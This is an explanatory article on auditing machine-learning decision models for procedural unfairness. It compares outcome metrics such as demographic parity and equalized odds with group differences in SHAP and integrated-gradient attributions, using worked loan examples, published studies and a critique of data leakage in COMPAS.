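# Using explanation disparities to audit models for procedural unfairness

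## What would it mean for a model to reason differently about two groups?

Lenders, courts and employers use machine-learning models to help them make decisions about people. Such a model is a formula that a computer has fitted to records of past cases, such as which borrowers repaid their loans. The field of algorithmic fairness studies whether these models treat groups of people fairly, and most of its measures compare the decisions each group receives. A smaller and newer line of work compares explanations of the decisions, meaning accounts of which facts about a person pushed the model's output up or down. If the explanations differ between women and men, the model may be applying different criteria to them even when it approves both at the same rate. That would violate procedural fairness, which concerns how a decision is made rather than its result.

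A loan model turns some numbers into another number, and its "reasoning" here just means how the output depends on the inputs.

### A loan model and two groups

Take an invented lender whose model uses four features, a feature being any input about the applicant. They are yearly income and total debt (both in thousands of dollars), years in the current job, and the percentage of past loans in the applicant's neighbourhood that went unpaid. The model computes

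$$\text{score} = 42 + 0.5 \times \text{income} - 1 \times \text{debt} + 2 \times \text{job years} - 1.5 \times \text{neighbourhood default rate}$$

and the lender approves anyone who scores 50 or more. The average applicant earns 60, owes 20, has spent 5 years in the job and lives where 8% of loans went unpaid. That person scores exactly 50.

The applicants belong to two groups, A and B, which might be two races. Race is a protected attribute, a characteristic like sex or age on which decisions may not lawfully or fairly depend. The model does not take race as an input, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. However, *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) points out that the remaining features may carry the same information. Such features are called proxies. If A and B mostly live in different parts of town, the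 neighbourhood default rate is a proxy for race, and income may be a weaker one. A proxy can also predict repayment in its own right, which is a large part of why these cases are hard to judge.

Suppose that 100 people from each group apply, and that the lender somehow knows who would have repaid. (A real lender learns this only about the people it approves.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
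| Would repay | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Approved | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 45 of 60 (75%) | 35 of 40 (87.5%) |
| Approved, among those who would not | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |

Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions, or equal distributions of scores, across groups. The lender meets this requirement exactly on approval rates. Equalized odds requires the groups to have equal true-positive rates (the third row) and equal false-positive rates (the fourth), but the lender's groups differ by 12.5 percentage points on each. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) averages the two differences, which gives an equalized-odds (EO) gap of 0.125, just over its 0.10 threshold for calling a model fair. Here "EO" means equalized odds, but Wang and colleagues use it for equal opportunity, a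 weaker requirement that covers only the true-positive rates.

The lender could satisfy equalized odds by approving 80% of good risks and 20% of bad risks in both groups. But because the groups repay at different rates, it would then approve 56 people from A and 44 from B, which violates demographic parity. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of the field by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), cites a more general result that no useful model can satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration together when the underlying rates differ. Calibration means that a predicted 70% chance comes true 70% of the time in each group.

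Both requirements are outcome metrics, meaning an auditor can compute them from decisions and true results alone. If the lender used a different formula that approved the same people, every number in the table would stay the same.

### Fair outcomes and fair procedures

The study of procedure separately from outcome began in psychology. In the early 1970s the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran simulated legal disputes under different rules, and they summarised the work in their 1975 book, *Procedural Justice: A Psychological Analysis*. According to Bobocel and Gosse's 2015 history of the field, *Procedural Justice*, their central finding was that disputants preferred procedures that let them control the evidence and present their own case, and thought them fairer, even when a third party kept full control of the verdict. Thibaut and Walker also held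 that fair procedure and fair outcome are objectively independent, since a flawed trial can still convict a guilty person. Similarly, a lender can approve creditworthy applicants for unsound reasons.

Wang and colleagues and Popoola and Sheppard both cite Thibaut and Walker as precursors of their own work, but the connection is loose, because Thibaut and Walker's disputants wanted a hearing, which a scoring formula doesn't provide. Their work is closer to that of Gerald Leventhal, another social psychologist, who in 1980 proposed six rules by which people might judge a procedure. It should be consistent across people and over time, suppress bias, rest on accurate information, allow mistakes to be corrected, reflect the concerns of everyone it affects, and fit prevailing ethical values. Comparing explanations between groups mainly checks whether a procedure is consistent across people.

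Leventhal's rules were largely speculative when he proposed them, as Bobocel and Gosse note, though support came later. In *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), Tyler counted four studies of the six rules, all of which found consistency to be the main criterion. One of them found that consistency across people mattered more than consistency over time. But when Tyler interviewed 652 Chicago residents who had recently dealt with the police or the courts, he found seven criteria that independently shaped whether they thought the authorities had acted fairly. These included honesty, an effort to be fair and the chance to be heard, but not consistency. This is weak evidence against the rule, because people who deal with a police officer may have no way of knowing how the officer treats others. Still, a model could be consistent and lack most of what people mean by a fair procedure.

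Two legal terms roughly follow the same divide. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, while disparate impact means that a neutral rule burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification. Computer scientists have reused these terms, but not always with their legal meanings. For example, the formula labelled "disparate treatment" in Bian and You's catalogue of fairness measures uses only approval rates.

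### Asking people which features are fair

Procedural fairness reached machine learning as a question about inputs. In 2018 Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, defined the process fairness of a model as the share of people who consider every one of its features fair to use. If $U$ is the set of people surveyed and $U_f$ is the subset who accept feature $f$, a model with feature set $F$ scores

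$$\frac{\left|\bigcap_{f \in F} U_f\right|}{|U|}.$$

Suppose that at least 85% of the public would accept income, debt and years in a job as grounds for a loan decision, but only 40% would accept the neighbourhood default rate. The lender's model can then score no higher than 0.40. Adding a feature can never raise the score.

To get real judgments, the researchers recruited 200 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, for each of two datasets. One contains criminal records from Broward County, Florida, where courts used COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The other covers police stops in New York. The workers said whether each feature was fair to use, whether it was fair if it made predictions more accurate, and whether it was fair if it made one group more likely to be wrongly predicted high-risk. On the Florida data,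 they rated the current charge and prior offences as fairest, the juvenile record lower, and features such as sex and race lowest. Approval fell a good deal when a feature would increase disparity, and fell further among very liberal workers than among very conservative ones.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then trained a model on each of the 512 possible subsets of the nine Florida features. Models with high process fairness were less accurate, partly because age predicts reoffending well and many people object to its use. These models also had similar error rates for whites and non-whites, and the same pattern appeared in the New York data. In both datasets, the features people approved of happened to have little correlation with race. The researchers warn that the link between process fairness and similar error rates can fail when approved features are correlated with race.

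A companion survey, *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018), examined the reasons behind the ratings. It asked 576 people whether it was fair to use ten kinds of question from the COMPAS questionnaire in bail decisions. Of the Mechanical Turk respondents, 95% thought it fair to use current charges, while 71% thought it unfair to use education and school behaviour. A majority rejected five of the ten, and none of those five was race or sex. Respondents also rated each feature on eight properties, such as relevance, privacy and whether a person can choose to change it. A single simple classifier predicted the fairness judgments from those ratings with about 88% accuracy, so people seem to reason alike once they agree on the facts. But they often disagreed about the facts, especially about what causes what. The two properties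 that concern discrimination between groups did not significantly improve the prediction, so a comparison between groups addresses only part of what these respondents found unfair.

The feature-based definition has a gap too, because it gives the same basic score to every model that uses the same inputs, whatever the model does with them. A lender that put almost no weight on the neighbourhood would score the same as one that relied mostly on it. Wang and colleagues make this objection, and report that neural networks trained in the ordinary way on the COMPAS data, with race among the features, showed no clear bias towards either group in their explanations. To tell such models apart, an auditor has to look at how each one uses its features.

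### Feature attribution

A feature attribution is a list of numbers that measure how much each feature pushed one prediction up or down, relative to the prediction for a reference input, which papers usually call the baseline. For pictures, the baseline may be a plain black image, as in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025). For loan applicants, it is often the average person.

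The most common method in this field is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Begin with the model's average output, when nothing is known about the applicant. Reveal the applicant's features one at a time and note how far the expected output moves as each one arrives. The size of a move can depend on what came before it, so repeat this for every possible order and take the average. In symbols, the attribution of feature $j$ for person $x$ is

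$$\phi_j(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v_{S \cup \{j\}}(x) - v_S(x)\bigr],$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $v_S(x)$ is the model's expected output given only the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$. With the lender's four features there are 24 orders. With thirty features the sum runs over more than half a billion subsets $S$, so software approximates it.

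Averaging over the orders matters when one feature's effect depends on another. Suppose the lender added a 10-point bonus for applicants with more than 6 years in the job and less than 15 of debt. The average applicant meets neither condition. For an applicant who meets both, we keep each feature at its average value until it is revealed. If job years are revealed first, they add none of the bonus, and debt then adds all 10 points. If debt is revealed first, job years add all 10. Averaging the two orders gives each feature 5 points.

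Computing $v_S$ requires choosing how to fill in the unknown features. One option is to estimate them from the known features, but then a feature that the model never uses can receive credit because it is correlated with one that the model does use. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives an example in which an unused feature gets as much credit as the used one. With this option, race could receive a non-zero attribution in a model that has no input for race. The other option is to fill in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, which avoids this problem but can produce combinations of values that a real person could hardly have.

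Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues' *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), work differently. Move in a straight line from the reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$. At each point, measure how steeply the output $f$ changes with feature $j$. Add up those slopes and multiply by the distance the feature has travelled:

$$\text{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha.$$

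The method requires a differentiable model, so it suits neural networks but not decision trees. Its attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the person's score and the reference score. Several sets of axioms uniquely determine this formula, though *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each set fixes the path and the class of attributions in advance.

For a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, both methods reduce to one short rule. The slope for feature $j$ is its weight $w_j$ everywhere. Revealing the feature moves the score by the same amount whatever came before. With the average person as the reference, the attribution is therefore the weight times the person's distance from the average:

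$$\phi_j(x) = w_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j).$$

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) states this for any linear model, but for Shapley values it also requires the method to treat the features as independent.

Now take one applicant, Dana, from group B.

| Feature | Dana | Average | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 52 | 60 | 0.5 | −4 |
| Debt | 14 | 20 | −1 | +6 |
| Job years | 8 | 5 | 2 | +6 |
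| Neighbourhood default rate | 12 | 8 | −1.5 | −6 |
| Total | | | | +2 |

Dana scores 52, two points above the average applicant, and the lender approves the loan. Her neighbourhood lowered her score by 6 points, more than her low income did. These effects depend on the reference the auditor measures from. If group B's average income were 54 and the auditor measured from there, Dana's income would lower her score by 1 point instead of 4. The average person is also an odd reference for yes-or-no features, since the average of a sex variable may be half female and half male.

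### Four meanings of "the same treatment"

Attributions let us define more exactly what it would mean for the lender to treat A and B alike. There are at least four possible definitions, and the same model can satisfy one but fail another.

In one sense, a model reasons the same way about two groups if it applies a single formula to everyone, so that changing a person's group but none of their other features leaves the score unchanged. The lender's model passes this test because group is not an input. It would fail if the lender used a separate formula for group B, with a weight of 0.8 on income and −1.5 on debt, and with the constant set to 34 so that the average applicant still scored 50. Applicants from the two groups could still get the same score. Suppose one applicant from each group earns 70, owes 26, has 6 years in the job and lives in an area where 8% of loans went unpaid. Both score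 51, but income adds 5 points and debt subtracts 6 for the applicant from A, while income adds 8 and debt subtracts 9 for the applicant from B.

That pair also fails a requirement that comparable people should have similar attributions. A matched pair is two people from different groups who are similar on the features the auditor considers relevant. Wang and colleagues define group procedural fairness as similar people in the two groups going through similar decision processes. Popoola and Sheppard propose a probabilistic version, in which explanations should have the same distribution in both groups among people who share the relevant features. With $E$ for the explanation, $G$ for the group and $R$ for the relevant features, this makes $E$ independent of $G$ given $R$, or $E \perp G \mid R$. The result depends largely on which features count as relevant. If the auditor matches people on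 all four features, the lender's original formula passes automatically. If the auditor leaves out the neighbourhood, an A applicant from an area with 5% defaults gains 4.5 points while a matched B applicant from Dana's area loses 6. An auditor cannot settle by calculation whether a neighbourhood's record is a legitimate ground for a loan decision.

A stricter standard drops the matching and requires attributions to have the same distribution in the two groups as a whole. This resembles demographic parity, applied to reasons instead of decisions, and for the lender it also implies demographic parity. Attributions add up to the distance from the reference score, so if the full lists of attributions have the same distribution in both groups, and the reference is the same, the scores also have the same distribution. A model that applies one formula to everyone can easily fail this standard. If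 average income is 66 in group A and 54 in group B, and income has a weight of 0.5 for everyone, income adds 3 points on average in A and subtracts 3 in B.

The remaining candidate is a difference in the quality of the explanations. Explanation stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and fidelity is how closely it matches what the model actually does. Under the lender's linear formula, everyone gets equally stable explanations, because another thousand dollars of income always moves the income attribution by half a point. If the lender restores the bonus for debt below 15, explanations for people near that threshold can change sharply after a trivial change in debt. If more of group B is near the threshold, group B gets less stable explanations. Fidelity can also differ between groups when the explanation comes from an approximation such as LIME, which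 fits a simple linear model around each person (described in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023)). The approximation may be good where one group's applicants cluster and poor where the other's do.

An explanation disparity is any measured difference between groups in the content or quality of explanations. Even a model that ignores group membership will rarely produce a disparity of exactly zero in a finite sample. An auditor therefore needs to compare the disparity with a null score, which is the value the measure takes when group membership makes no difference. The auditor can obtain a null score by shuffling the group labels, for example.

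The published methods test different things under similar names. Wang and colleagues compare attributions between similar people, while other measures in Popoola and Sheppard's survey compare attributions, or their stability, across whole groups. Popoola and Sheppard regard all of these as partial versions of their single condition. Wang and colleagues, however, treat a gap in explanation quality as a matter of whether the explanations are fair, not the model's decisions.

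## Why can a model pass outcome tests and still use different criteria for different groups?

Since outcome metrics ignore the applicants' features, a lender can judge two groups on quite different grounds without any effect on the test results.

### One lender with two rules

Suppose a lender approves applicants from group A if they earn at least $60,000, and applicants from group B if they have been in their job for at least 5 years. Each group has 100 applicants, with the same mix of incomes, job tenures and repayment.

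| Income and job tenure | Applicants in each group | Would repay | Decision in A | Decision in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, long tenure | 35 | 32 | Approve | Approve |
| High income, short tenure | 15 | 8 | Approve | Refuse |
| Low income, long tenure | 15 | 8 | Refuse | Approve |
| Low income, short tenure | 35 | 2 | Refuse | Refuse |

In each group, the lender approves 40 of the 50 people who would repay and 10 of the 50 who would not. Both groups have a 50% approval rate, an 80% true-positive rate and a 20% false-positive rate, so the lender satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds exactly. But 30 of the 100 applicants in each group would get the opposite decision if they belonged to the other group. For example, someone who earns 70 and started their job last year gets a loan in group A but not in group B.

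Feature attributions differ between the groups. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, each group's rule has an average output of 0.5. When each rule is explained separately, income adds 0.5 to that average for every approved applicant from A, and job tenure adds nothing. For every approved applicant from B, these contributions are reversed. This holds even for the 35 people in each group whom both rules would approve.

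Two different rules can easily agree on the outcome metrics. In a group of this size, there are more than $10^{20}$ ways to pick 40 of the 50 good risks and 10 of the 50 bad ones, and all of them give the same rates. The lender can also apply different criteria to A and B without using race as an input. If A and B live in different neighbourhoods, a decision tree (a model that sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions) can start with the neighbourhood, then use income in some areas and job tenure in others.

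An auditor could also catch this lender without explanations, by comparing approval rates among similar applicants. Among those with a high income and short tenure, the rate is 100% in A and 0% in B. This comparison is easy with two yes-or-no features, but thirty such features have over a billion combinations, almost all of which would have no applicants.

### One rule whose effects cancel

Groups can also have equal outcomes and different attributions when the model applies a single formula to everyone. The lender in the earlier example gave half a point for each thousand dollars of income and 2 points for each year in the job. Suppose that applicants from A average $64,000 in income and 4 years in the job, that applicants from B average $56,000 and 6 years, and that the groups are otherwise alike. Relative to the overall averages of $60,000 and 5 years, income adds 2 points to the average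 A applicant's score and job tenure subtracts 2. The signs are reversed for the average B applicant. The two effects cancel in each group, so both groups have the same average score.

*Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which both groups have the same distribution of scores, not just the same average. The model adds two features, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2$, and a fair coin flip assigns each person to group 0 or group 1. Each person also gets two random numbers. $U$ is drawn evenly from between −3 and −1, and $V$ is drawn from a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. In group 0, $x_1 = V$ and $x_2 = U$. In group 1, $x_1 = U$ and $x_2 = V$. Everyone's score is $U + V$, so the score carries no information about the group. But the attributions for $x_1$ do, because they follow a bell curve in group 0 and a flat distribution in group 1.

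The published calculation understates the difference between the groups. Mougan and colleagues measure each group's attributions from that group's own average, so the two groups' attributions differ only in the shape of their distributions. Their general formula for linear models uses one average for everybody, which here is 0 for both features. Measured from that shared average, $x_1$ adds an average of 2 points in group 0 and subtracts an average of 2 in group 1.

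If we change a person's group but not their features, the two-rule lender may change its decision, but this model won't, because it only sums the two features. Ferrara (2026), one of Mougan's co-authors, reprints the example in a doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, and writes in the introduction that when effects cancel like this, people still face "distinct, biased decision logic" depending on their group. That is true of the two-rule lender, but in the example the same formula applies to both groups and only their features differ. If repayment does depend on the sum, the error rates also match, and the model is accurate. An auditor who knows only that attributions differ between groups can't tell whether the model uses different rules for each group or applies one rule to groups with different features.

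### Equal results through unequal weights

Efforts to make outcomes fairer can introduce different criteria for different groups. The most direct way to equalise approval rates is to set a lower pass mark for the group with lower scores. Training a model to satisfy demographic parity can have a similar effect that is harder to notice.

In *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect with a logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum into a probability. They kept only the protected attribute and features weakly correlated with it, then set the protected attribute's weight by hand. They scored each model's procedural fairness from 0 to 1, where values near 1 mean that similar people from the two groups get indistinguishable explanations.

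When group membership had a weight of zero, the procedural score was close to 1, but the groups still had unequal rates of favourable predictions because they differed in the data. Weights in favour of the advantaged group widened this gap. Small weights in favour of the disadvantaged group narrowed it, but larger ones opened a gap again. At an intermediate weight, a model could come close to demographic parity by giving people points for belonging to the disadvantaged group.

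Standard fairness training can reduce outcome gaps without making a neural network's decision process fair. One experiment tested three established methods of enforcing demographic parity on six real datasets and one artificial one, with the protected attribute among the inputs. All three methods greatly reduced the gap in outcomes, but the procedural score, where low values indicate unfairness, stayed near zero on most datasets. It fell on COMPAS and on a dataset of law students (LSAT), where ordinary training had given scores of 0.62 and 0.42. After ordinary training, the protected attribute had favoured the advantaged group on five datasets and neither group on COMPAS and LSAT. After training for demographic parity, it favoured the disadvantaged group on all seven.

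Wang and colleagues then trained the networks for procedural fairness instead, adding a penalty for any difference between a person's attributions and those of the most similar person in the other group. The table gives results before and after this change.

| Dataset | Procedural score | Gap in rates of positive predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.013 → 0.747 | 0.180 → 0.154 | 85.1% → 84.0% |
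| COMPAS (rearrest) | 0.619 → 0.982 | 0.239 → 0.261 | 68.1% → 68.3% |
| LSAT (bar exam) | 0.422 → 0.808 | 0.201 → 0.063 | 89.9% → 89.5% |
| Average of all seven | 0.158 → 0.917 | 0.191 → 0.122 | 84.4% → 83.5% |

On average, procedural training also reduced the gap in outcomes, and it lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The high procedural scores are not surprising, since the training penalty was similar to the score, so the changes in outcomes are more informative. On COMPAS, race had almost no influence on the predictions after procedural training, yet the gap in outcomes between the races grew slightly.

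The researchers attribute such leftover gaps to bias in the dataset, meaning that the groups have different rates of favourable results in the records. For three of the real datasets, where this difference was small, they resampled the data to enlarge it. Such a difference could reflect discrimination, real differences in behaviour, or both, and the cause matters for judging the models trained on demographic parity. Someone who thinks the records reflect past discrimination may see extra points for the disadvantaged group as a correction, but under the procedural score, a preference in either direction counts as unfair.

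Under both definitions of procedural fairness considered here, a model can pass an outcome test and fail the procedural one, but only the first definition allows the reverse. The COMPAS network could get a procedural score of 0.98 and still violate demographic parity because the score compares only similar people. Mougan and colleagues instead require attributions to have the same distribution across whole groups, and a model that meets this requirement must also satisfy demographic parity. Popoola and Sheppard's survey calls outcome fairness and procedural fairness "genuinely independent" because models can have both, either or neither, which is true under the first definition but not the second.

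### How weakly the two kinds of measure move together

Evidence on how often the measures disagree in practice comes from *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), which compared them across 140 trained models. The models covered every combination of seven training methods, four datasets (Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and Bank Marketing) and five splits of each dataset. One method had no fairness constraint, five were existing fairness methods, and the last was Popoola and Sheppard's own, FairX, which penalises explanation disparity during training. For each model, they computed the EO gap and an explanation disparity, which measures how much a person's attributions change when the reference input switches from a typical member of one group to a typical member of the other.

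The correlation between the two was 0.244, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The EO gap explained about 6% of the variance in explanation disparity. Results varied by dataset:

| Dataset | Correlation |
|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.383 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.263 |
| Adult | −0.018 |
| COMPAS | −0.117 |

Each of these four figures comes from only 35 models, so the margin of error is roughly ±0.33. The true correlation on Adult could plausibly be 0.3. The models are also not independent observations, because different splits of a dataset share much of their training data.

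Including FairX, which lowers explanation disparity by design, seems not to have weakened the correlation much. Popoola and Sheppard publish an average for each method on each dataset, and the correlation among those 28 averages is about 0.3 with or without FairX.

On COMPAS, five of the seven methods had the same EO gap of 0.023, while their explanation disparity ranged from 0.034 to 0.193. Popoola and Sheppard take this as evidence that models with similar error rates can reach their predictions in very different ways. But only FairX had a low disparity, and the other four methods were all between 0.163 and 0.193. In a separate COMPAS test of FairX's components, a network with no fairness constraint had a disparity of 0.030, compared with 0.193 for the unconstrained network in the main experiment. Popoola and Sheppard don't explain this difference, which is larger than the one between FairX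 and ordinary training in the main experiment.

### A probable leak in the COMPAS data

A more serious problem with the COMPAS result is that the five methods also shared an F1 score of 0.967, far higher than published models achieve. F1 combines the share of predicted rearrests that happened with the share of actual rearrests that the model predicted, and its maximum is 1. Predicting whether someone will be rearrested within two years is hard. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, got 64.1% accuracy with logistic regression, and Wang and colleagues' ordinary network got 68.1%. The COMPAS tool itself is right about 65% of the time and has an F1 of 0.62, according to figures in Barenstein's *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019).

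A likely explanation is that one of the inputs gave away the answer, which researchers call data leakage. The news organisation ProPublica assembled the dataset in 2016, and its file has two columns about rearrest. One records whether police rearrested the person within two years, which is what models are supposed to predict. The other records whether they did so at any time before the data collection ended. Barenstein's cross-tabulation shows that the columns disagree for only 220 of 7,214 people, whose rearrests came after the two-year mark. A model that simply copied the second column would correctly flag all 3,251 people with a rearrest within two years and wrongly flag those 220. Its F1 would be

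$$\frac{2 \times 3251}{2 \times 3251 + 220} = 0.967,$$

which is exactly the reported figure. This is not proof. Popoola and Sheppard used a reduced version of the file with 6,172 people, and they don't name their 18 input features. But a leak would also explain why five different training methods ended up with the same F1 and the same EO gap to three decimal places. If one column nearly settles every prediction, the fairness methods have little left to change. The differences in explanation would then tell us very little about models that have to predict rearrest from a person's history.

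The file has another flaw that can reveal the outcome to a model. ProPublica meant to include only people it could follow for two years. It correctly dropped people with shorter records who had not been rearrested, but it kept those who had. As a result, Barenstein found, all 998 people in the file screened after 1 April 2014 count as reoffenders, so a model could use the screening date to predict rearrest. The error also raised the file's two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists this leakage among the known defects of the official release.

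Bank Marketing, which records a Portuguese bank's attempts to sell deposits by telephone, has a milder version of the problem. One feature is the length of the last call, which the bank can't know before the call is made. Le Quy and colleagues report that 98.5% of clients said no when the call lasted under two minutes, while 48.4% said yes when it lasted over ten. Wang and colleagues used all 16 features, including call length. A model that uses call length may explain past sales well, but the bank couldn't use it to choose whom to call, so the criteria it uses are a poor guide to how a usable model would treat the groups.

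Even with clean data, a weak correlation between the EO gap and explanation disparity would show only that the two measure different things, not that explanation disparity measures unfairness. A column of random numbers would also correlate weakly with the EO gap. A better test is to build a known unfairness into a model and check whether the measure detects it. Wang and colleagues did this for their procedural score by setting a model's weights by hand, and the score fell as the weight on the protected attribute moved away from zero in either direction. Their test covers only the simplest kind of unfairness, in which the model uses the protected attribute directly. Popoola and Sheppard report no such test of their disparity measure.

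## How do auditors compare feature use across whole groups?

The simplest comparison is to average each feature's attribution within each group and subtract. Take the first lender again, which scores everyone with one linear formula. Suppose it has equal numbers of applicants from A and B, with these averages:

| Feature | Average in A | Average in B | Weight | Average attribution in A | Average attribution in B | B minus A |
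|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66 | 54 | 0.5 | +3 | −3 | −6 |
| Debt | 22 | 18 | −1 | −2 | +2 | +4 |
| Job years | 4 | 6 | 2 | −2 | +2 | +4 |
| Neighbourhood default rate | 6 | 10 | −1.5 | +3 | −3 | −6 |
| Total | | | | +2 | −2 | −4 |

Income and neighbourhood each cost the average B applicant 6 points relative to the average A applicant, while lower debt and longer tenure each win back 4. The differences add up to −4, which is exactly the gap between the average scores of 48 in B and 52 in A. (The approval rates could still be equal, because they depend only on how many people in each group reach 50.)

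### Splitting a gap into features

Scott Lundberg, who co-wrote the paper that introduced SHAP, proposed this breakdown in 2020. It also works for models that aren't linear. A person's attributions always add up to their score minus the reference score, so if both groups have the same reference, it cancels when we subtract one group's average from the other's:

$$\bar{f}_B - \bar{f}_A = \sum_j \left(\bar{\phi}_{j,B} - \bar{\phi}_{j,A}\right).$$

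Here $\bar{f}$ is a group's average score and $\bar{\phi}_j$ is its average attribution for feature $j$. If the auditor used each group's own average as its baseline instead, every average attribution in the table would be zero.

Chance also produces differences. If applicants' incomes have a standard deviation of $20,000, the income attributions have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 applicants in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Chance could plausibly produce a gap of 2 points but would be unlikely to produce a gap of 6.

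SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial for the software, tries the method on a simulated lender with 10,000 applicants, about half of them women. Four hidden traits, such as income stability and spending restraint, determine who defaults, and sex has no influence. The model predicts default from job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. When the records are accurate, women and men have about the same average predicted risk. The simulation then introduces errors that affect only women's records:

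| Error in women's records | Women's average predicted risk | Feature behind the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Income under-reported by up to $30,000 | Higher | Reported income |
| Late payments under-reported | Lower | Late payments |
| Defaults under-reported | No clear gap | None |
| Defaults under-reported, and the model has a feature correlated with sex | Lower | The correlated feature |
| As above, and job histories under-reported | No clear gap | The correlated feature and job history, in opposite directions |

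In the last row, the breakdown shows two errors that are hidden in the total. The third row is less reassuring because the lender's records of who defaulted are wrong for women, and neither measure detects it. They miss the error because no feature is correlated with sex, so the model can't reproduce it.

When the correlated feature accounts for a gap, the fault may lie in the feature itself or in the default records. The tutorial distinguishes between these by training another model with sex as an input. The gap attributed to the correlated feature moves to sex, which points to the default records, while the gap attributed to job history does not move. But this works because the simulation rules out real differences in default between women and men. If such differences existed, the model could attribute them to sex too.

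SHAP's tutorial acknowledges a similar ambiguity about income, since the breakdown looks the same whether the lender under-reports women's income or women really earn less. The simulated model is also easy to explain because it adds up the separate effects of each feature, with no interactions.

*On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) raises the further objection that this kind of breakdown ignores causal links between features. Suppose that B applicants earn less partly because their neighbourhoods have few good jobs. The table lists 6 points under income and 6 under neighbourhood, even though neighbourhood caused part of the income gap.

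An auditor can also measure how much the gaps cancel out. In the loan table, the four gaps add up to 20 points if their signs are ignored but only 4 if they are kept, so 80% of the disparity cancels out. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026), a paper on medical image classifiers, proposes a "cancellation ratio" but treats it as a diagnostic, not a standard of fairness. A lender could have no cancellation and still count all four features against group B.

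### Explaining the fairness measure itself

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, applied Shapley values to the fairness measure instead of the model's output. Let $f(x)$ be the predicted probability of a favourable result, let $a$ be 0 or 1 depending on the person's group, and let $p(a)$ be that group's share of the population. They explain the quantity

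$$g_a(x) = f(x)\,\frac{(-1)^a}{p(a)},$$

which is positive for people in group 0 and negative for people in group 1. Its average over everyone is the difference between the groups' average predictions, so the Shapley values of $g$, averaged over everyone, add up to the demographic parity gap.

For demographic parity, this is Lundberg's breakdown in another form. The factor $(-1)^a/p(a)$ stays fixed while the method fills in unknown features, so it only multiplies the person's ordinary Shapley values. Averaging the result over the population gives the average attribution in group 0 minus the average in group 1. The two methods therefore agree if they explain the same output and fill in unknown features the same way. Starting from the fairness measure lets an auditor substitute a different one, and Begley and colleagues also give versions for equalized odds and for parity among people who share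 certain legitimate features.

Begley and colleagues tested the method on the Adult dataset, where the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year and sex is the protected attribute. Earlier research had shown that a developer can retrain a model to hide the importance of a protected attribute while barely changing its predictions. They retrained their own model this way. It gave the same prediction as the original for more than 98% of test cases, and the gap between the sexes fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The contribution of sex to the gap dropped to zero, but the contributions of marital status and relationship (a person's role in the household, such as husband or wife) rose because the model had switched to using them as proxies for sex.

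Begley and colleagues conclude that a developer can't hide unfairness from their method, because the feature contributions must still add up to the gap between groups. A developer indeed can't hide the total gap, but an auditor can compute that from the predictions alone. The method adds the breakdown by feature, which changed a good deal between two models whose predictions agreed for almost everyone.

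The breakdown was more useful after the model was trained to satisfy demographic parity. Marital status and some other features still favoured one sex, but the sex and relationship features offset them almost perfectly. This fits later experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which such training made networks favour the disadvantaged group. The breakdown also helps auditors judge whether a feature is legitimate, because they can compute each feature's contribution to accuracy in the same way. In the original Adult model, marital status contributed more to accuracy than any other feature and was also a major source of the gap.

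In *Does a Fair Model Produce Fair Explanations?*, Yang and Howe (2024) averaged the attributions of neural networks within protected groups and found that the averages can differ even when a model is fair by outcome measures. They then trained models with a penalty for such differences, called GroupWise Attribution Divergence, and compared it with existing penalties for unfair outcomes. The explanation penalty tended to preserve accuracy. Outcome penalties usually reduced the differences in explanation too, though Yang and Howe show that they aren't guaranteed to. Combining both penalties gave further improvements.

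Lundberg's equation suggests why the guarantee is missing. The gap in average scores can't be larger than the combined size of the feature gaps, so shrinking every feature gap towards zero also shrinks the score gap. But the score gap may shrink only because the feature gaps offset each other more, even if none of them gets smaller.

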